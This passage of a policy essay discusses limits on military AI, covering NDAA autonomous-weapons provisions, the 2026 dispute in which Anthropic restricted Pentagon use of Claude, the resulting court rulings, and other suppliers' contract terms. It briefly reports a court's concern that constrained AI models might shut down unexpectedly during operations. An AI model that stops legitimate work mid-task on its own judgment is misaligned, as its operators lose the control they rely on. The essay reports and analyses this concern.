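A committee's draft is not binding, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warned in July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from the drafts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the whole bill on 8 December. The United States will have a legal ban only if the provision survived the negotiations and the bill becomes law. Enforcement would then need staff, but the Pentagon's operational testing office, which under the committee's draft would check that autonomous weapons work as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

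Congress has had more success in making the Pentagon report what it does. Basumallik and colleagues list an annual report, required through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. If Congress published those notices, China would learn when the United States had waived its own review, but the United States would learn nothing comparable about China, because no Chinese legislature questions the Central Military Commission in public.

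### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American company, tried to hold the Pentagon to a limit that the law did not impose. The Pentagon had used the company's Claude AI models in military operations since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for permission to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

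On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out.

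In a statement quoted by Built In, Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by saying that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops and civilians. It opposed domestic surveillance on different grounds, as a violation of fundamental rights. The reliability objection weakens as the software improves, so Anthropic's limit on weapons is less permanent than a red line between states would have to be. In court, its side argued that a government unhappy with the terms could decline to buy, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

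Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued for the government that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) added that armed forces cannot plan properly when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid something that Congress had approved.

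NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were fighting over an option that neither expected the Pentagon to use soon. Similar disputes arise in arms control, where governments often resist giving up options they have no plans to use.

The courts have split over the two designations, which Hegseth based on different laws and Anthropic challenged separately. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the wider bans, finding that the government had retaliated against a critic. She called the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless" (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular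 AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the company remains shut out of military contracts.

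### Whether suppliers' terms can support a limit between states

Other suppliers accepted broader terms. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February that allows all lawful purposes. OpenAI says the contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, that clause forbids little that the Pentagon would otherwise permit. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, which may be a stronger limit because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. Google had already dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording.

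A government can get around one company's refusal by buying from another, building its own software or downloading a free model. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia carried commercial modules running their own targeting code, and no supplier could object. Even a company that keeps its restrictions may be unable to tell whether a customer on a classified network is obeying them.

A Chinese general would have little reason to rely on an American company's contract, and no Chinese supplier is known to have publicly refused its own armed forces anything similar. The September ruling makes such contracts even less reassuring. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court's concern about software that stops working in battle would apply equally to a software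 lock installed at a rival's request.

Beijing followed the dispute. When China's defence ministry called for human primacy in March, its spokesman Jiang Bin was answering a question about the American demand for unrestricted use, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". A rival thus learned from the dispute, as it had not from any summit statement, that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open and was willing to cut off a major supplier over it.

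Suppliers could help more once governments had agreed on a limit. Each state could require its contractors to build in the human key and to keep a second copy of the approval log outside the armed forces. An officer who wanted to hide an unapproved strike would then need help from a company's engineers, any of whom might disclose it. China and the United States would still have to trust each other's engineers to speak up, and the Chinese engineers would be taking a much greater personal risk.
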